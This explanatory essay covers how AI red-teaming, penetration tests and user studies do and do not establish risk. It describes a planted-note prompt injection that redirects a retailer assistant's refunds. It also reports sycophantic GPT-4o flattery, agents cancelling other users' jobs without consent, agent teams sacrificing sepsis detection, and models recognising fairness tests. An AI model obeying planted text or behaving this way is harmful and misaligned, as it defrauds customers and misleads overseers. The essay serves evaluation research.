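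Nasr and colleagues found that adaptive attacks broke most of the published defences that had resisted fixed attacks. This is the closest evidence on what a retest can miss. A filter that blocks the original note has only been shown to resist a fixed attack, which is the easier test. The study covered research defences and well-resourced attackers, so it doesn't show how often ordinary commercial repairs fail.

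Even with the original note, a retest can wrongly suggest that the flaw is fixed. The attack worked in 30% of runs, so a tester who tries it once has a 70% chance of seeing it fail even if the retailer has changed nothing. With nine runs, the chance that all of them fail drops below 5%. If the true success rate was 12%, the bottom of the confidence interval, getting below 5% takes 24 runs.

A stronger fix makes the payment service refuse any refund to a card that didn't pay for the order, however the seller words the note. The retailer should also check that legitimate refunds still work, since a service that rejects everything would pass a security retest.

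The assistant may still obey planted notes, and it could cancel someone's order or reveal an address if its tools allow it. The retailer has blocked one way to get the money, but the model still has a weakness that the retailer may be unable to remove. The report should record the refund problem and the model's weakness as separate findings, so that the second stays open when the first is fixed.

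When an agent's abilities account for most of the score, OWASP similarly advises limiting what the agent can do. In its example, a flaw that scores 2.1 under CVSS reaches 7.1 under AIVSS, and OWASP says that patching the flaw alone would barely reduce the risk. That conclusion follows from the formula, not from measurements of real repairs. Even if the payment check gets the strongest mitigation rating, the planted note's score falls only from 7.9 to 5.3. OWASP justifies this limit by arguing that no defence fully contains an unpredictable agent, but calls the figure provisional. The limit looks too pessimistic for the payment check, which ordinary code enforces outside the model.

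Access limits don't help with every finding. Cobalt's *State of LLM Security Report 2025* (2025), from a company that sells penetration tests, describes four anonymised findings. The advice for a fraud-detection system that leaked personal data was to restrict the fields the model could read, and for a financial analysis tool that went beyond its intended scope, to tighten permissions and add a sandbox. But when testers got an AI tutor to discuss topics unsuitable for its pupils, the recommendations were better filters and a revised system prompt. The harm was in the text itself, so there was no separate system, such as a payment service, where a check could be added.

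### How many findings companies fix

Cobalt also publishes figures from its customers' tests. Its *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year* summarises the 2026 results, and *The AI Pentesting Pulse* (2026), also from Cobalt, adds details. The overall and API figures for 2025 come from SC Media's *GenAI vulnerabilities fixed only 21% of the time after pentesting* (2025).

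| | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk share of LLM findings | 32% | 32% |
| High-risk share of all findings | 13% | 12% |
| High-risk LLM findings resolved | 21% | 38% |
| API findings resolved | Over 75% | 77% |
| Time to resolve a high-risk LLM finding | 19 days | 36 days |

These are shares of findings, not of applications, so they don't mean that a third of LLM applications have a serious flaw. One badly built product could contribute a dozen findings. The share also depends on how many minor flaws testers report. For example, three serious flaws make up 12% of the findings for a website if testers also report 22 minor ones, but 33% of the findings for a chatbot if they report only six minor ones.

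Cobalt's testers rated the severity of the findings, and the company benefits if AI products look risky. An outside institute, Cyentia, analysed the data but used the testers' ratings. Cobalt argues that because the figure was 32% in both years, it isn't a result of inexperience with a new technology. But the 2025 figure pools LLM tests since 2022, and if the 2026 figure does too, the two share many findings.

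The rise in the repair rate from 21% to 38% is encouraging but hard to interpret. Prompt injection made up 11.5% of LLM findings in 2024 and 37.6% in the 2026 data, so either the products or the way testers classify flaws changed a lot. If prompt injection is harder to fix than ordinary flaws, customers improved more than the overall rates show. Cobalt says two high-risk flaws remain open for each one fixed, but its percentages give a ratio of 1.6 to one.

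Cobalt says repairs now take longer because customers used to fix only the easy flaws and have started on harder ones that need redesign or a supplier's help. That is plausible, since the average covers only flaws that customers fixed. But the size of the increase is uncertain, because the 2025 report calls its figure of 19 days a mean, while the 2026 article calls both the earlier and later figures medians.

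Gunter Ollmann, Cobalt's technology chief, says so many flaws stay open mainly because customers depend on model suppliers and can't repair the models themselves. This can't be the whole explanation, because SQL injection was the most common finding in Cobalt's 2024 LLM tests, at 19.4%, and customers can usually fix that in their own code. The 2025 report also mentions pressure to launch quickly, a lack of expertise and decisions to accept the risk. None of the figures distinguish a repair that blocks one prompt from one that removes a permission.

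### Who sees what

The retailer's security staff and engineers need the full report, including the planted note, the conversations and the steps to repeat the attack. The retailer has good reason to restrict it, because anyone who obtains it before the flaw is fixed has working instructions for theft. The model's supplier may need the part about the model obeying planted text, but not the retailer's order records.

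Managers usually read a summary with counts by severity, and many also want to know how findings relate to rules and standards. Gautam writes in *Advancing AI Red Teaming* that HackerOne's reports now link each accepted finding to several risk frameworks for compliance staff, boards and regulators. Gautam adds that these links aren't a certification and don't guarantee compliance.

Managers can be unaware of late repairs that their engineers know about. In Cobalt's 2026 survey of 450 security professionals, 57% of executives believed their organisation consistently met its deadlines for fixing flaws, but only 15% of the practitioners who do the work agreed. The survey covers all kinds of software and doesn't show that short reports caused the gap.

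A business customer who asks the retailer for evidence of testing typically gets a letter, written after the retest, that lists the testing company, the dates, the scope and perhaps the number of open findings. If the letter lists a high-severity finding as resolved, the customer can't tell whether the retailer changed the payment service or blocked a phrase, or whether the tester repeated the attack once or 24 times.

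The retailer could safely disclose much of this, because the number of attempts, the days of work, the excluded systems and the type of repair give an attacker little help. The Tech Coalition's *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI* covers an area where publishing prompts could be especially harmful, and it still recommends communicating methods, scope and limitations clearly. It also suggests adding context when companies share results externally.

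## Risks that need real users, time or institutions to appear

A tester can prove that a retailer's AI assistant can send a refund to the wrong card by making it do so, but this kind of test can't show that customers trust its advice too much or that it has eliminated call-centre jobs. Those harms depend on what thousands of customers and employers do over months, and they can occur without an attacker.

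### Four conditions for proof by attack

Adversarial probing can establish a risk on its own if four conditions hold:

1. A tester can cause the event alone, without ordinary users, a long wait or other organisations.
2. People agree on what counts as a failure.
3. One event is enough to show harm.
4. The harm does not depend on how real people respond to the output.

The planted order note meets all of these conditions. The testers control both the seller's and the customer's account, the retailer's rules forbid the refund, a single payment is enough to cause a loss, and that loss doesn't depend on what the customer thinks of the reply. Most social harms meet fewer of them.

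| Risk | Tester can cause it alone | People agree on failure | One event shows harm | Independent of people's response | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data leakage | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nothing, to prove that it can happen |
| Unauthorised actions | Yes | Yes, if the rules are clear | Yes | Yes | Nothing, to prove that it can happen |
| Dangerous instructions | Yes | Partly | No | No | A comparison with people who lack the model |
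| Discrimination | Partly | Partly | Rarely | Partly | Rates across matched cases |
| Bad advice | Partly | Often | Rarely | No | A trial with real users and a comparison group |
| Emotional dependence | No | No | No | No | Studies that follow users for months |
| Overreliance | No | Partly | No | No | Experiments in which the advice is sometimes wrong |
| Effects on jobs or public debate | No | No | No | No | Long-term monitoring outside the company |

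The entries are judgements about typical cases. For example, most discrimination shows up only as a difference in rates between groups, but a single racist insult is harmful by itself.

Dangerous instructions look easy to test, because a jailbreak either produces them or doesn't. But Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, point out that red-team exercises end once the harmful text appears. Nobody then learns whether a person could use the text, or could have found the same help with a search engine. They propose measuring "uplift", the ratio of what people achieve with the model to what they achieve without it:

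$$U = \frac{\text{performance with the model}}{\text{performance without the model}}$$

If 5% of novices complete a task with ordinary tools and 20% complete it with the model, $U$, the ratio of the two rates, is 4. A rise from 1% to 4% gives the same ratio, so a reader also needs the underlying rates. If nobody succeeds without the model but some succeed with it, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model has given people a new ability. They also recommend testing the model alone to see whether the person contributed anything. Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use harmless substitute tasks, and the results are only informative to the extent that those tasks resemble the real one.

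The table's column on agreement uses a distinction that Feffer, Sinha and colleagues make in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024). They call a risk "consentive" if people agree on its definition and its danger in any context, and "dissentive" if people may disagree. Leaked private data is their clearest example of a consentive risk, and hate speech is an example of a dissentive one. Of the 104 research papers they surveyed, 69 dealt with dissentive risks, 19 with consentive ones, 14 with both and two with neither. They admit that real risks lie on a spectrum, and some of their examples are debatable. For example, they class insecure code as unacceptable in every context, but a computer security teacher might ask for some.

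When people disagree about whether an output is harmful, a tester who produces it has shown only that it met the tester's own definition of harm, though the harm may still be serious. Even when people agree on what is harmful, that agreement isn't enough for a test to establish that the harm will occur. Everyone accepts that a person with a brain haemorrhage should go to hospital, but whether a chatbot leads that person to stay at home depends on what they type and whether they follow the answer.

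### Three layers of evaluation

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) sorts evaluations into three layers. The capability layer covers the AI system and its outputs, the human interaction layer covers what happens to people who use the system, and the systemic impact layer covers effects on society, the economy and the environment.

Misinformation is one example. A capability evaluation can measure how often a model makes false statements, but whether people believe them depends on who is reading and how the product labels its output. Whether people then lose trust in shared sources of news depends on institutions such as fact-checkers. A low error rate in the laboratory therefore doesn't answer the other two questions, though researchers can study all three at the same time.

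Attacks on the retailer's assistant mostly provide evidence about the capability layer. They also provide some about human interaction, because they show how much effort it takes to misuse the assistant. Assessing bad advice, overreliance and emotional dependence requires evidence from the human interaction layer, and assessing effects on jobs requires evidence from the systemic layer. Discrimination can occur in all three layers. A model may write worse replies to some customers, those customers may find the product harder to use, and the combined effect may widen an existing inequality.

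Weidinger and colleagues argue that a short test can miss a real harm because some effects appear only after repeated exposure, and others are too small to detect in individual conversations but matter across a whole population. Most of the evaluations they knew of by October 10, 2023 were at the capability layer. Even there, coverage was uneven. Of the 83 evaluations they found of how systems represent or demean social groups, 60 covered only text, and about 17% dealt with bias concerning occupation and gender, with gender treated as binary. The review is three years old, so the balance may have changed.

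### Medical advice with and without users

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference between the medical knowledge in a model and what its users get from it. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

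The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to four groups. Three groups each had a chatbot, running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
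|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group compared with people using the models | 1.76 times the odds | No significant difference |

The control group, which had no chatbot, chose about as badly as the chatbot users, so the drop from 56% to 44% doesn't show that chatbots talk people out of the right decision. The chatbots made no measurable difference to that choice, but their users were worse than the control group at naming what might be wrong.

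In the transcripts of their conversations with users, the models mentioned a relevant condition 66% to 73% of the time, well below their score when given the full scenario. Users often left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Users also failed to pick out the good suggestions. The models offered an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and the users' final lists were barely more accurate.

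A red team could have found some of the failures. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A tester could have recognised that the advice to lie down was wrong. But an expert tester would probably not have discovered the problem with incomplete messages, because someone who knows which symptoms matter tends to mention them.

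Cheaper substitutes for real users did not predict the results. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while its users scored below 20%. They then replaced the participants with language models that played patients. These simulated patients did better than people, choosing the right action 57.3% of the time and naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. How well they identified conditions was unrelated to which scenarios real people found hard.

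This is a reason for caution about simulated customers, though less so about simulated attackers. A simulated fraudster only has to find one conversation that releases the money, while a simulated ordinary customer has to misunderstand, forget and give up as real people do.

Bean and colleagues collected the data between August and October 2024, so the models are old. Participants also acted out written scenarios and were not ill or frightened themselves. Newer models know more medicine and may be better at asking about symptoms that users leave out. The researchers leave open whether a model that scores higher when tested alone would help its users, and finding out would take another trial with people.

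### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's checks.

Before a launch, OpenAI ran automated evaluations of general behaviour and of skills such as mathematics and coding. Experienced staff also talked to the model, and a small number of users tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, although OpenAI also tested answers about subjects such as suicide and health. It red-teamed only frontier models and risky new kinds of product.

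The automated results for the April update generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. None of the launch evaluations tracked sycophancy. Some staff testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction and released the update. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

More attacks might not have changed the outcome. A tester could have got a flattering reply within minutes, but people disagree about where encouragement becomes flattery, and one such reply seldom hurts anyone. Somebody had to decide that this behaviour was a failure and then measure how common it was.

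The A/B test included real users, but it measured whether they liked the answers. People often like being agreed with, so a more sycophantic model could score better. The update also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks may have contributed to the problem. The training and the test therefore relied on similar signals, and neither measured whether the advice was good for the user.

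A small trial can also miss rare harm even if it measures the right thing. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the failure, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. At that scale, a harm too rare to appear in the trial could affect tens of thousands of people.

Monitoring after the launch worked faster. OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on a Friday, and by Sunday user feedback and its own data had made the sycophancy clear. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began a rollback that took about a day. But a change in tone is unusually easy to notice, and growing emotional dependence would not show up in a weekend. OpenAI partly acknowledged this in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), in a passage quoted on its community forum, where it said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's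 interactions with ChatGPT evolve.

The episode shows that a set of tests missed a behaviour that users soon noticed. OpenAI didn't say how many people the behaviour harmed. The company promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the numbers look good. Monitoring can reveal unexpected problems that later tests then check for.

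### Three kinds of test on the same applications

NIST's ARIA pilot tried to collect evidence from both attackers and ordinary users. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, reports that five organisations submitted seven applications for three tasks: discussing a television series without spoilers, planning meals and planning travel. Each task had its own guardrail, a rule about what the application should share and withhold.

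NIST tested at three levels. In model testing, it sent a fixed list of three to eight prompts for each task. In red teaming, people tried to break the guardrails, for instance by getting a recipe that contained a forbidden ingredient. In field testing, people used the application for an ordinary purpose until they had what they needed, then answered questions about it, including whether they would cook the meal or take the trip.

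According to the instructions in NIST's report (2025), the harmless tasks stand in for serious ones. Spoilers represent private or dangerous information, and invented landmarks represent confident false statements. This makes the exercise safe for the public, but an application that keeps a plot twist secret might not protect a medical record as well.

The report gives example validity and reliability scores for three of the applications. The scale runs to 10, and a higher score means more risk.

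| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

A different level of testing produced the highest risk score for each application. The travel planner looked almost free of risk until people attacked it. The television guide scored worst with people who were not attacking it, so a report based only on red teaming would have somewhat understated its risk. NIST warns against comparing applications because their tasks differ. Comparing the levels also needs care, because the field score includes users' opinions and the model-testing score does not.

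Those opinions sometimes differed from the judgements of the people who annotated the conversations. For the meal planner in field testing, the users' answers gave a risk score of 2.03 and the annotators' labels gave 3.56. For the television guide, the users' answers gave the higher score, 5.00 compared with 3.58. The two groups answered different questions, so neither was necessarily wrong. But a satisfied user of the meal planner may have missed something, such as an ingredient that a guest can't eat.

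Annotators could disagree about whether even a simple guardrail had been violated. Seven of them labeled 508 conversations. Of the initial labels that gave a clear answer, 29% were violations, and in another 111 cases the annotator couldn't tell. In the set that NIST calls calibrated, the share of violations was 18%. A percentage from field testing therefore depends on the judge, just as an attack success rate does.

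Field testing at this scale can provide some evidence about what ordinary users encounter and which of them have problems. But the pilot consisted of single sessions, so it can't show what habits form over months. NIST's *ARIA Program Companion Document* mentions workforce effects only as a possible later extension.

### Failures that arise between agents

Some failures can arise from several AI agents working at once, even without a human victim or attacker. If the retailer replaced its assistant with separate agents for refunds, deliveries and complaints, and customers sent agents of their own, testing each agent separately might reveal little about what they do together. Two studies from autumn 2026 compared groups of agents with a single agent doing the same work.

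*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that serve different people but share a resource. It tested up to five models on 77 scenarios in four simulated settings, usually running each scenario 20 times per arrangement. In one arrangement, a single coordinator served everyone. In another, each person had a separate agent, and the agents could message each other. The table shows results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the settings, as a share of the best possible outcome.

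| Shared resource | One coordinator | One agent per person | One agent per person, with the best fix tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | 64% | 30% | Above the coordinator with 4 or 8 people |
| A queue for software changes | 92% | 81% | 97% |
| A clinic's calendar | 84% | 71% | 95% |

In the fourth setting, a shared food order or booking, the coordinator fulfilled a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

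The failures took different forms. With the computing budget, agents became passive as the group grew. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Those runs usually scored higher overall, so a test that recorded only the group's total would have rewarded the behaviour. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents tended to book urgent patients on a later day rather than move a routine appointment.

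The fixes also depended on the setting. A lead agent that ranked jobs by value helped with the computing budget, and stricter booking instructions helped in the clinic. The gap is therefore not inherent in using separate agents, but the designers had to observe the group to learn which instruction was missing.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that share a goal. It compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

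No program could meet both the safety goal and the cost goal. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and meeting the safety goal meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even if everyone else were sent home at $500 each, the average cost would be $1,445 per patient. The experiment therefore measured which goal the agents sacrificed, over about 30 runs for each model and arrangement.

Teams of agents sacrificed more safety than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's detection rate for sepsis was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, which means it missed about 16 or 17 more patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and between one and five for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points, while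 the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A small gap on one task therefore did not predict a small gap on the other. On a third task, writing consulting proposals, one older model had a clear gap and most of the others had smaller ones.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap in the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility. When several agents shared the work, each kept to its own module, tested the complete program less often and was less likely to fix harmful results it found. Differences in testing, discovery and attempted repairs statistically accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage. This evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive, because the model that labelled the transcripts knew how each run had ended, although it had to quote evidence for every label. In the news task, the same behaviours explained part of the gap for only one model.

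Neither reviews by other agents nor a group chat reliably helped. The most dependable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent that had authority to fix problems anywhere in the program. All the agents were Claude models, so teams of other developers' models may behave differently.

Testers can run such experiments before launch if they build the whole arrangement. Simulation is also more credible here than in medicine, because the simulated agents are the same programs that would run in practice. But they are still poor substitutes for people. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) gave agents and 240 human participants the same traffic warning. The agents made similar choices and kept avoiding a road that would have been quicker. No agent averaged under an hour, while 129 of the people did. Avoiding the road was a plausible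 choice for any one agent, and it caused delays only because so many agents made it.

### What red teams can show about social harms

Red teams still have reason to look for social harms, since people with relevant knowledge can find examples that a general tester would miss or misjudge. The best-documented attempt is *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), a method developed at Google DeepMind. In January 2024, 225 people attacked one of the company's models in 8,360 conversations. A program assembled their instructions from up to five settings, including the rule to break, the type of use and, for hate speech and stereotypes, the group to target.

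Medical professionals judged the medical conversations, and members of the targeted group normally judged hate speech and stereotypes. Two people rated each conversation and explained why. If their ratings differed widely, a third person read both explanations and gave another rating.

Members of the targeted group judged that the rule was broken in 45% of cases, compared with 39% for outsiders according to the paper's table (its text gives 30%). The difference was statistically significant for hate speech (50% versus 41%) but not for stereotypes. Group members more often noticed indirect references and supposedly positive stereotypes, but they had no significant advantage as attackers. The evidence supports bringing in affected groups to judge the results, but is weaker on whether they find more failures.

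STAR also found that the model was not significantly more likely to produce hate or stereotypes about any one race or gender. It was more likely to do so about some combinations, particularly some groups of non-White women, than the separate figures for race and gender suggested. Single examples would not have shown this pattern, but the fixed structure of the instructions made it possible to compare groups. The comparison covers only deliberate attacks, so it does not establish what customers would encounter in ordinary use.

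The study grouped conversations by subject and compared three red-teaming collections with conversations that real users had flagged as undesirable. Advice and recommendations was the most common subject in the flagged conversations, at 30%, but made up less than 1% of the attacks. Part of the difference is deliberate, since STAR's testers had instructions to look for other harms. Users may also flag an answer merely because it is unhelpful.

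Paired tests go further towards measuring discrimination. A researcher sends the same job application many times, changing only a detail such as the applicant's name, and can then trace any consistent difference in the decisions to that detail. The researcher doesn't need real applicants or agreement on whether a particular reply sounds prejudiced, but does need many cases. If the retailer's assistant granted disputed refunds to 50% of one group and 49% of another, a tester would need about 39,000 independent conversations per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Matching the conversations can reduce that number considerably.

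Results of such tests vary. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) ran 24,024 paired job postings on each of 14 models. One model favoured White-sounding names. The models with a significant gap in favour of Black-sounding names had gaps of 0.4 to 3.0 percentage points. The direction of the gap reversed between older and newer models. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) summarises earlier audits, including one in which Black women got the least advantageous advice and another in which White women got the best hiring and salary recommendations.

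Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, investigated whether test design explains some of these contradictions. They sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, asking for a rating, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking. None of the 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 positions, about as large as any demographic effect they measured.

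They also found that models usually identified obvious fairness tests. When four candidates had identical applications apart from their names, the models always ranked them equally, and when asked about the purpose of the request, they described it as a fairness or bias test in 89% of cases. That figure fell to 2% when the researchers hid the comparison among candidates of differing quality. An obvious paired test may therefore produce a reassuring tie that is weak evidence of fairness in ordinary decisions.

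The null result has limits. In hiring, the study was precise enough to rule out a ranking penalty as large as one reported in earlier work, but in lending and triage it was not. Names are also a weak signal of race and gender, and the same models might react differently to dialect or an explicit statement of race or gender.

Red teams and paired tests can give the retailer examples and hypotheses. A tester from an affected group might notice that the assistant becomes curt when a customer writes in dialect, and a paired test could measure how often that happens. The retailer would have to compare outcomes for similar complaints in its own records to learn whether this curtness costs real customers money. It may not know which group each customer belongs to, and guessing from names would introduce errors.

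To measure overreliance, the retailer could randomly give some customers the assistant and others the ordinary help pages, then check who solved their problem correctly. To measure emotional dependence, it would need to contact the same people repeatedly, including those who had stopped using the product. One company can't measure most effects on jobs or public debate. The retailer can count its own call-centre staff, for example, but it can't see whether the people it no longer hires find work elsewhere.

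## Whether tests give false assurance

Even with a clean penetration test, few bug bounty reports and a low attack success rate, the retailer's assistant could give customers bad advice. The tests didn't measure the advice, so this isn't a flaw in them. But the results give false assurance if customers, insurers or regulators take them to mean that the assistant is safe. Critics call this "security theater", meaning measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer.

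Feffer and colleagues' 2024 survey applies the phrase "security theater" to some uses of AI red-teaming. They think red-teaming is worth doing and that companies may use it effectively in private. They object to presenting it as an answer to every possible risk when public definitions of it are so vague, and argue that doing so calms regulators more than it solves problems.

The paper's case studies support both sides. They cover six exercises with public reports, on systems including GPT-4, Bing Chat and Claude 2. All six found harmful or risky behaviour, and none led to a decision not to release the model. A developer who fixes a flaw has good reason to go ahead with release, but outsiders often couldn't tell whether the flaw had been fixed. The sample may also be skewed, because a company that abandoned a model after a bad test would probably never have published a report on it. In every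 case, though, red-teaming exposed behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, which suggests the exercises were not just for show.

The charge that tests give false assurance combines several claims that need different evidence. Critics say that tests leave out social harms, that summaries omit the tests' limits, that readers conclude the application is safe in general, and that tests replace other safeguards.

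### Social harms and the scope of tests

In August 2023, more than 2,200 people at the hacker convention DEF CON attacked eight language models from companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Friedler, Singh and colleagues (2023) describe their observations of the event in *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*. The organisers set 21 challenges, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number or to claim to be a licensed therapist. Judges accepted about half of all submissions, but this isn't an attack success rate, since participants presumably submitted mostly the conversations they thought had worked. Because the challenges were fixed in advance, the exercise could not reveal harms that nobody had thought of, and some participants said it therefore wasn't red-teaming.

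The exercise did address social harm. One challenge was to make a model assert that some group of people is less valuable than others. This tested whether a model would write the sentence, but not what happens when a model with that tendency helps to sort job applications. Tests often cover socially harmful text but leave out its effects on people.

A tested product can still fail in ways the tests didn't cover. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update went through the company's launch checks, none of which tracked sycophancy. The case doesn't show, however, that anyone trusted the update more because of those checks.

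The critics disagree about the remedy. Majumdar and colleagues want red-teaming to run from a system's first proposal to its retirement, with policy experts and ethicists on the team. In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues drew on 26 interviews and observation of three public events. They argue that red teams should also examine the organisation that builds a model and the society in which it is used. They credit public events with teaching people how models fail, but object that these events let people judge only finished systems.

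Feffer and colleagues, by contrast, think researchers already spend too much effort on outputs that people disagree about and too little on failures that everyone would condemn. Friedler and colleagues also consider red-teaming a poor way to assess contested ideas like fairness, and would leave those to impact assessments, outside audits and public consultation.

The narrower remedy seems better for preventing false assurance. Reviewing the retailer's staffing plans, training data and effect on the high street might be useful, but if all of that counted as red-teaming, a buyer who read that the assistant had been "red-teamed" would learn even less than now.

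Tests can be narrow in scope even when testers act in good faith. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 people who build or reuse collections of attack prompts. Nineteen worked on single-message attacks. None had collaborated on red-teaming with experts outside computer science, although several saw the need. One said it takes a professional to judge whether a model's instructions for making poison gas are accurate.

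Ten of the 22 reused existing collections and so adopted other people's definitions of harm. Those definitions came from ordinary, defensible decisions. One participant picked mostly prompts about illegal acts because fake news about celebrities seemed less severe. Another's team gathered a list of social stigmas, then kept the ones that seemed reasonable to them and to people living in the United States. A tester who later runs such a collection against the retailer's assistant inherits these decisions, probably without knowing about them.

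Fifteen of the participants were PhD students, and only three of the 16 industry practitioners invited agreed to take part. This makes the study weak evidence of what happens inside companies, though it is still good evidence of how attack collections become narrow.

### Pressure inside organisations

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, come closer to company practice. They interviewed 17 practitioners in China, two in trial interviews and 15 in the formal study. Participants included in-house testers, outside contractors, product managers and university researchers.

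Timing was a common problem. Eleven participants described red-teaming that began only after the software had been built, and four described it starting just before release. By then, fixing a flaw in the basic design is expensive and delays the launch. One contractor recalled his boss hinting, on the fifth day of a test, that they should let the defenders (the blue team) win to save trouble later.

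Another contractor's team attacked weather-forecasting software. They got in through a back door, paused the sensors connected to the AI system and generated reports of invented disasters. Managers at first thought the reports might make good social media promotion. Then they grew angry and ordered the attacks to stop. According to the contractor, the defenders could not repair the flaw, which was in the system's architecture.

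Resources were uneven too. In one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers. In another, the whole red team was four part-time interns. Testers in that position may find a serious flaw but will struggle to make a department head delay a launch over it.

Compliance narrowed the tests in a different way. One expert described receiving a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor the internet. The testers wrote prompts to see whether the system would reproduce any of the terms. A clean result shows little beyond how the system handles those terms, so the retailer's assistant could pass and still send a refund to a thief.

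An engineer at an e-commerce company said the company aimed to be the "second least" compliant, because regulators were unlikely to single out any one firm in an industry where violations were common. Being the safest, the engineer said, would mean sacrificing customers' experience.

External requirements could also give testers more influence. A tester of a virtual try-on app said that early results fell short of what Apple's App Store required for release, which put the whole project under pressure. A minimum standard gives a junior tester a requirement to cite when the product director wants to launch, though it may also encourage companies to do no more than the standard requires.

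Familiarity narrowed testing even where nobody applied pressure. One participant said that in-house testers who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for flaws along the same lines, and so become less creative. A manager told another tester to skip attacks already documented online, assuming the engineers had fixed them. Many findings stay open in Cobalt's figures, so that assumption should be tested.

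An interview study, like a red-team exercise, can show that something happens but not how often. Ren and colleagues recruited partly through participants' own contacts, and more than half of the participants had under a year of experience. All worked in China, where lists of forbidden content may shape testing more than elsewhere. Nobody checked their accounts against their managers'. Even so, a buyer has reason to ask who could stop a test and whether anyone did, because a manager who ends a campaign on the fifth day reduces the number of findings in the report without improving the product.

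Majumdar and colleagues write that red-teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise" unless a company tracks the issues testers find, repairs them and checks the repairs. Whether a test gives false assurance therefore depends partly on what happens afterward, which a certificate issued on the last day of testing cannot reflect.

### What companies say and what readers infer

Testers often state the limits of their tests. Penetration-test reports give their scope, and Anthropic withheld results because it thought its model's awareness of the test had spoiled them. But these limits usually appear in a long document, while most people see only a sentence in an announcement.

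According to *AI Red-Teaming is a Sociotechnical System. Now What?* (2024), AI providers present red-teaming as proof of public responsibility, and regulators count on it to prevent social harm, while the public knows very little about how the work is done. The six cases in Feffer and colleagues' survey fit this description, since only three came with published examples of the harmful behaviour and none with full cost figures. They concede that publishing attacks can help attackers, but see much less risk in publishing costs or naming the areas that testers knowingly left untested.

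*Security practices in AI development* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2025) offers a theory of why people accept safety claims despite the limits of preference training and red-teaming. Developers train models on human preferences so that the models refuse harmful requests, but people give incomplete and inconsistent feedback, and the models may generalise wrongly from it. Red-teaming is supposed to find the remaining gaps, but it can't find all of them.

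To explain why, they borrow an argument about ordinary software. Each yes-or-no decision in a program can double the number of routes through it, so a program with 30 independent decisions has

$$2^{30} \approx 1.07 \text{ billion}$$

possible routes. Predicting how the untested ones will behave requires an assumption about how errors are distributed, and nobody knows that distribution. The same goes for a language model.

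Spelda and Stritecky conclude that the tools alone can't explain why safety claims have become acceptable. In their account, the tools can show less than the public wants, and companies make up the difference with visible risk-management routines and announcements of research programmes to solve the remaining problems.

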